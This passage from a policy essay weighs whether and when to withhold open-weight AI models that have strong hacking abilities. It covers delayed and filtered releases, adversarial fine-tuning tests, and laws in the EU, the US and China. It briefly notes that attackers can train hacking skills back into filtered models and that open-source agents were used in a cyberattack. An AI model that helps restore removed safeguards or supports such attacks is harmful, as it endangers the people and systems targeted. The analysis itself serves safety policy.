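Two weeks is also close to normal practice. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after announcing the model. Based on Moody's median of 87 days, a developer would have to wait about three months to give a typical organisation time to install fixes for the flaws a model can find. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so at that pace a three-month delay would mean publishing each model's weights after Z.ai's own service had moved to a newer model. That could benefit the company, since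 customers who wanted the newest model would have to pay Z.ai for it.

A developer could also release two versions of a model. Moonshot, for example, could offer a version with full hacking skills to vetted security teams through its own service, and publish only the filtered version. Moonshot could then monitor use of the riskier version, while everyone else could still host the filtered one privately.

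Licence terms are a weak alternative. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

### When to withhold the weights

Withholding the weights is the only measure that stays fully effective, as long as nobody steals them. It also deprives the public of the most benefit, so a developer needs a rule for when to withhold weights.

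Moonshot has stated something close to a release limit. It aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, and Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every developer treated that three-month gap as a rule, the lag for hacking could never fall below three months. But AISI already estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, so the rule would usually have no effect.

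A three-month rule might have delayed GLM-5.3 slightly. Z.ai reports that the model scored 54% on the ExploitBench hacking test. GPT-5.5, which had been public since April, scored 41% in CAISI's tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 78% in Z.ai's comparison, but it had been public only since 9 June, so Z.ai would have had to wait until 9 September, a week or two longer than it did.

The rule also treats models with safeguards the same as models without them. Fable 5 blocks hacking requests, so its release, however long ago, did not give attackers the ability that GLM-5.3 gave them. The rule also moves with the closed frontier, so it would permit any level of danger three months after a closed developer reached that level.

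A fixed threshold avoids both problems if the developer tests what the model could do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and this contributed to the decision to publish.

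That approach is not the norm. Özcan and colleagues found no shared standard in 2025 for deciding when to release weights. They note that Meta released its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### Laws and reviews

Governments could require such tests, but existing rules reach open-weight models unevenly.

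| Measure | Status | Reach over open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Covers them, with exemptions that end for models posing systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covers them above a compute threshold, but requires disclosure rather than approval |
| White House review of frontier models | Voluntary | Reportedly omits them so far |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Pending in the US Senate | Would cover them above a compute threshold |
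| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | In force | Cover them, with a focus on content |
| China's export controls on AI | Draft, with registration already required | Would cover powerful models before their first publication |

The EU's law is the broadest of these. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, whether or not it publishes the weights. The accompanying Code of Practice accepts that developers can hardly monitor misuse of an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues say the Code steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model.

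American rules would miss many important models. SB 53 and the Senate bill both start at 10^26 training operations, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. A follower with fewer chips is even more likely to stay below that threshold. SB 53 also reserves its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

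The voluntary federal review examines closed models, whose developers can still fix a weakness after release, but leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can fix once they are released. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as well.

China has the most influence over release limits because the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

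China's draft export controls of 16 October reflect both aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies and that the commerce ministry wants, among other things, to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Companies would need permission to transfer restricted technology abroad, but the procedure would be simpler for open source, and anything already public would be exempt.

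*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) reports that a large language model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The ranking test would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The controls don't apply to it because DeepSeek has already published it.

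So far, the controls have not stopped releases. State-affiliated media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply if it chose to. The conditions are based on a model's size and rank rather than tested danger, so the system currently lets Beijing block a release but provides no safety standard for deciding when to do so.

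### The case against restriction

Critics of release limits worry mainly that they would reduce competition. Open-weight models give start-ups and universities a cheap alternative to a few American companies, which would gain if governments restricted their rivals. Anthropic used to complain about stolen intellectual property and now names safety as its main worry about open weights, and a sceptic can reasonably note that both complaints serve its interests. But independent testers can check whether a model can build a cyberattack, whatever Anthropic's motives. A limit on one dangerous skill also leaves most of the competition intact, as K3.1 Pro's programming scores show. A broad licensing system would do more damage, because large companies can afford lengthy testing and small ones often cannot.

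Privacy and research are also arguments for narrow limits. A hospital that keeps patient data on its own servers doesn't need a model that can attack the Linux kernel. Most research on how models work can use a filtered or older model. Security teams lose the most because they need the skill that the developer removes. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its breach because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so security teams would need vetted access to an unfiltered version before an emergency.

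The evidence of harm is limited. Özcan and colleagues, who favour limits, concede that by mid-2025 nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Axios has since reported that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, a serious incident but not a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues warn against waiting for proof, which might arrive only after the release of a model that nobody can withdraw. This is a good reason to test models before publication, but a weaker reason to ban models that pass or to assume that every increase in ability is dangerous.

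The benefits of openness are also uncertain. Because direct studies of advanced open-weight models are lacking, Özcan and colleagues infer the gains from related research, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither supporters nor opponents of a limit can convincingly quantify the benefits it would sacrifice or the harm it would prevent.

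The objection about borders is the hardest to answer. If the United States restricts publication, Chinese developers can still release models that anyone can download. The limit could then drive customers away from American developers without keeping anything from attackers. Lambert makes a similar point about voluntary safety work, arguing that the least careful developer determines how far a capability spreads.

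### How many developers have to agree

Lambert's point can be put as a formula:

lag for a dangerous ability = shortest lag among the developers who would still publish it

When one developer withholds a model, the lag grows only by that developer's lead over the next. In August 2026 that lead was considerable, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scoring 32%. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights, attackers might have had to wait a little over two months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. By then the gap between developers had narrowed, and because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was available, Moonshot's restraint alone probably gained nothing.

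The lag for hacking would grow reliably only if Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all agreed to limit releases. In Z.ai's comparison, the best open-weight models from all four score between 78% and 85% on a test of finding known flaws. The next obstacle would be an American model, Amazon's Ergo, which is almost three months further behind the closed frontier in general ability than K3.1 Pro. If hacking follows the same pattern, an agreement among the four would lengthen the lag by almost three months at most. Smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax could reduce that gain, so a rule set by China would work better than a promise among companies.

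Gaining more than three months would require Amazon and other American and European developers to join, which in practice means coordinated rules in at least China and the United States. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they have a place to discuss such rules. Beijing also has its own reason to act, because its draft controls cite the danger of AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, and attackers could use a model that anyone can download against Chinese infrastructure too.

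The agreement would also have to specify the right measure for each danger. Far more people can fine-tune a published model than can build one. Because attacks are easy to check automatically, a small team could train hacking skills back into a filtered model and publish the result. Developers would therefore have to delay or withhold the weights to guard against hacking, and they would lose customers by doing so. Filtering from the start of training could be enough to stop unskilled attackers from making biological weapons, and few customers would miss what it removes. The same developers would have to agree to this filtering, but each would give up much less than by delaying or withholding weights.
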